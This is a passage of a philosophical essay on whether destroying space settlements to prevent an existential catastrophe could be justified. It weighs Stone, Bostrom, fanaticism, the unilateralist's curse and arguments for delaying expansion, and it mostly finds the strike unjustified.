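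The reach test doesn't protect ordinary settlements from a pre-emptive strike. Suppose a settlement of 10 billion people exceeds the limit, a hundred billion equally large settlements are at risk from it, and a strike has an even chance of preventing a disaster. The test favours striking if the settlement has more than about a one in 50 billion chance of causing a disaster. An ordinary settlement with a one in a billion chance would be at fifty times that threshold. Even if the strike had to save ten lives for each life lost, the threshold would rise only to one in five billion.

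But this calculation ignores the danger from other settlements. If each of them also has a one in a billion risk, one will almost certainly start a disaster within the century anyway, so destroying a single settlement saves almost nobody.

The enforcer would have to destroy nearly all the settlements to make a difference. With N settlements left, the expected number of survivors is about N(1 − x)ᴺ, which is largest when N is 1/x, or a billion. Maximising that number would therefore mean killing ninety-nine people in every hundred, and the rest would still have a 63 per cent chance of dying that century. Any tolerable solution has to lower x everywhere, through monitoring or safer technology.

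Killing a settlement's inhabitants makes more sense when nearly every other settlement has only a tiny chance of starting an unstoppable catastrophe and this one is far more dangerous. But a single dangerous settlement is also the easiest to blockade or inspect.

Stone has doubts about the enforcer too, because it would be in deep tension with free will and might become corrupt or start a disaster itself. Stone also considers having neighbours jointly restrain anyone who exceeds the limit, but many civilisations would each have to keep their word. A gentler idea, which Stone credits to Jacob Watts, is a network of monitors that has little power of its own, watches only for preparations for a disaster and raises the alarm. Those who respond could then stop the preparations without destroying anyone's home.

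Limiting resources would not prevent dangers that need few of them. Self-replicating machines might need only one small factory. Stone also worries about ideas contagious enough to ruin every civilisation that hears them.

### Bostrom's last resort

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended a narrower use of force in *Existential Risks* (2002). He imagines a laboratory that has built a machine that can assemble almost anything atom by atom. Designs for tiny self-copying robots that could destroy all life are on the internet, other laboratories are close to building the same machine, and a defence is much harder to build than the robots. Most countries agree to restrict the machines until a defence exists, but a few refuse.

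Bostrom would first try to persuade these countries, then put pressure on them, and use force only if both fail. The force should be enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level and "no greater than is necessary". He thinks a country's decision to develop the machines without adequate regulation counts as aggression, even if the country has attacked nobody, because the decision endangers the rest of the world more than firing a few nuclear missiles in random directions would. But he accepts that many of the country's people bear little or no responsibility, and says it may be right to compensate them.

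He calls this pre-emption, but the robots might be years away, so it is closer to prevention. It's still much easier to defend than Stone's enforcer. The countries know the danger and have rejected a safer way of developing the same technology, so there is a good case that their leaders are liable. Bombing their laboratories might kill thousands, whereas destroying a settlement kills everyone in it and leaves nobody to compensate. Because everybody lives on one planet, inspectors could also arrive in hours and report what they find.

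The argument's weak point is its assumption that doing nothing would very probably end in extinction. Bostrom stipulates this, but a real government would have to show that it was true. The vaguer its evidence, the more its case would resemble the one for invading Iraq in 2003.

Calculations about new technology can also be badly wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. Bostrom has used the test to show that an official estimate of negligible risk can contain a hidden error. The possibility of such errors is a reason to worry about new experiments, but equally a reason to doubt a government's estimate that a rival's experiment will kill everyone.

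Bostrom's later "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate any civilisation that reached it under roughly present conditions. If that is true, he thinks safety may require a strong world authority and policing that can stop nearly anyone who is preparing mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a collar with cameras and microphones, at about $140 per person a year. He also suggests that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

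Locking up Bostrom's hundred innocent people would wrong them, as confining the boy in McMahan's Future Killer Case would wrong him. But the state could at least release and compensate the hundred. Such surveillance would also give a tyrant enormous power. Bostrom acknowledges this danger but does not say whether the benefits outweigh it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

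### Tiny chances of saving enormous numbers

Supporters of an early strike may reply that the number of lives at stake outweighs all these doubts. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential risk prevention as global priority* that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in the risk to humanity's whole future has enormous expected value. According to Torres, the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković calculates that about 10⁴⁶ people per century could live in our local supercluster of galaxies. Suppose killing a planet's 8 billion people would lower the chance of a supercluster-wide disaster by one in 10³⁰. In expectation, the strike would save 10¹⁶ lives per century, more than a million times as many as it took.

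Fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than any certain but modest good. Hayden Wilkinson defends it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He admits that it looks absurd but argues that the alternatives are worse.

One argument for it goes in small steps. A 99 per cent chance of saving a million planets seems better than certainly saving one. Cutting the chance by 1 per cent of its current value while multiplying the number of planets by a million seems better again. After about 7,000 such steps, the chance is below one in 10³⁰ and the number of planets is unimaginably large. If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries through the chain, then the last gamble is better than certainly saving one planet. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to find a step at which no number of planets, however large, could make up for a slightly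 lower chance, or deny that "better than" carries through.

Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton, would treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But if a hundred billion settlements each ignored a one in ten billion risk of causing a disaster, at least one would almost certainly cause it. Any cut-off would therefore have to apply to the combined risk of everyone following a policy, not to each decision separately.

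Another reply is that value has an upper limit, so saving 10⁴⁶ lives is not much better than saving 10²⁰. That stops the enormous numbers from dominating, but it implies that once enough people are safe, rescuing a billion more is worth very little. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every way to stop these numbers from dominating has a drawback of this general kind.

Even if Wilkinson is right, it doesn't follow that the killing is justified. Fanaticism is a view about which prospects are better, not about what one may do to people to bring about the best one. Someone could accept that a gamble is better and still hold that the people on the planet have a right not to be killed for it.

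A requirement about evidence, like Dipert's, would protect that right, because a one in 10³⁰ chance is far from strong evidence, however many lives are at stake. Requiring a certain number of lives saved for each life taken would not protect it, since 10⁴⁶ satisfies any ordinary ratio. Contractualists would reject the strike because each person on the planet would certainly die, while each person elsewhere would gain only a one in 10³⁰ better chance of survival.

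In practice, a strike could also cause the disaster. A weapon powerful enough to destroy a planet might set off vacuum decay, or frightened survivors might do so in revenge. The strike might also kill the people who would have discovered how to prevent it. Nobody can estimate any of these chances to within one in 10³⁰, so nobody knows whether the strike raises or lowers the risk. Multiplying 10⁴⁶ by an unknown change in risk that may be negative gives a fanatic no reason to fire.

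The number of future lives a strike could save also depends on how safe the future would otherwise be. If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last only about ten more centuries, however many galaxies it might otherwise have settled. The philosopher David Thorstad has made this point against people who think that reducing extinction risk has astronomical value. Stone's argument strengthens it, because if settlements will almost certainly destroy each other, removing one does not secure 10⁴⁶ lives. A strike could secure that many only if the remaining risk were about to become very low and stay low.

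### When several actors can strike

If several actors have the weapon, the one most convinced of the danger decides for everyone. Suppose a strike would be a mistake, and each of ten actors independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is necessary. The chance that at least one of them fires is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With a hundred actors it is over 99 per cent.

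Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They show that it arises even if everyone cares only about the common good, and they propose a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such situations. In the fiction discussed earlier, the Confessor at Huygens overruled his commander, and the admiral at Lusitania fired after Congress had told him not to.

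If six of the ten must agree instead, the chance of a mistaken strike falls to about three in a million. But when a strike is needed and each actor has a 60 per cent chance of realising it, a majority would approve it only 63 per cent of the time, whereas at least one actor would almost certainly strike if each could act alone. The rule also fails if all ten rely on the same faulty instrument, because their mistakes are no longer independent. A vote could take decades if the actors live around different stars.

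*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that acting without general consent usually does more good than harm. That may well be true of inventors and whistleblowers, because others can often correct their mistakes. But destroying an inhabited planet is irreversible, so it makes sense to accept some risk of failing to carry out a justified strike.

### Not expanding

With fewer settlements, there would be fewer places to watch and fewer people who might start a catastrophe. The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes furthest in opposing settlement. According to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, he considers space settlement itself a threat to human survival and thinks humanity should hold back for at least the next few centuries, and possibly forever.

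Peppiatt (2026), in *The Case Against The Stars*, makes a more limited argument, mainly out of concern that settlement would create suffering on an astronomical scale. It might spread factory farming, seed other planets with wild animals that suffer, or lead to vast numbers of mistreated digital minds. Peppiatt argues that we should not do something now if:

1. it is effectively irreversible;
2. it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe;
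3. we cannot yet reliably prevent that catastrophe;
4. we could do it later without giving up comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that starting irreversible settlement meets all four conditions. The argument also applies to Stone's disasters if their probability is non-negligible. It would rule out launching Stone's enforcer too, because Stone wants a system that nobody can overthrow, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it would stay benevolent.

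The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. In Ord's example, a civilisation with one planet has a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, so waiting on Earth for five centuries would carry a 41 per cent risk of extinction. But Caleb Peppiatt has since explained that the argument is against steps such as self-replicating probes and independent colonies that could expand further, and does not rule out settlement within the Solar System because it may be easier to govern. The risk in Ord's example is lowest with only six planets. A few self-sufficient settlements around the Sun might therefore provide most of the benefit of backups, although a disaster involving the Sun could still destroy them all.

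*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls Torres's picture of endless conflict largely flawed and warns that taking such arguments too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future. A permanent ban would be a very great loss on the total view, though not on the strictest reading of the asymmetry, because the people it prevented would have existed only if settlement were allowed. A delay would be a much smaller loss. Even *Why Colonizing the Galaxy Is the Highest Good*, in Nautilus, says the decision does not have to be made now and that keeping civilisation intact matters more for the time being.

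If other civilisations exist, our restraint would not make the galaxy safe. Stone thinks they would almost certainly trigger a disaster sooner or later, and a bubble may already be on its way. We would still have no target to strike, because we don't know where they are or whether they are dangerous.

Restraint on Earth is also vulnerable to the unilateralist's curse, since one government or company could launch a ship that the rest opposed. Enforcing a moratorium would still be far easier to justify than destroying settlements. Inspectors could ground a ship before anyone boarded it, and in the worst case a government would have to use force against a crew who had chosen to go. If an early ship got away, it would probably be slow. Stone expects that a faster ship could catch up even decades later and try to persuade the settlers to accept common rules.
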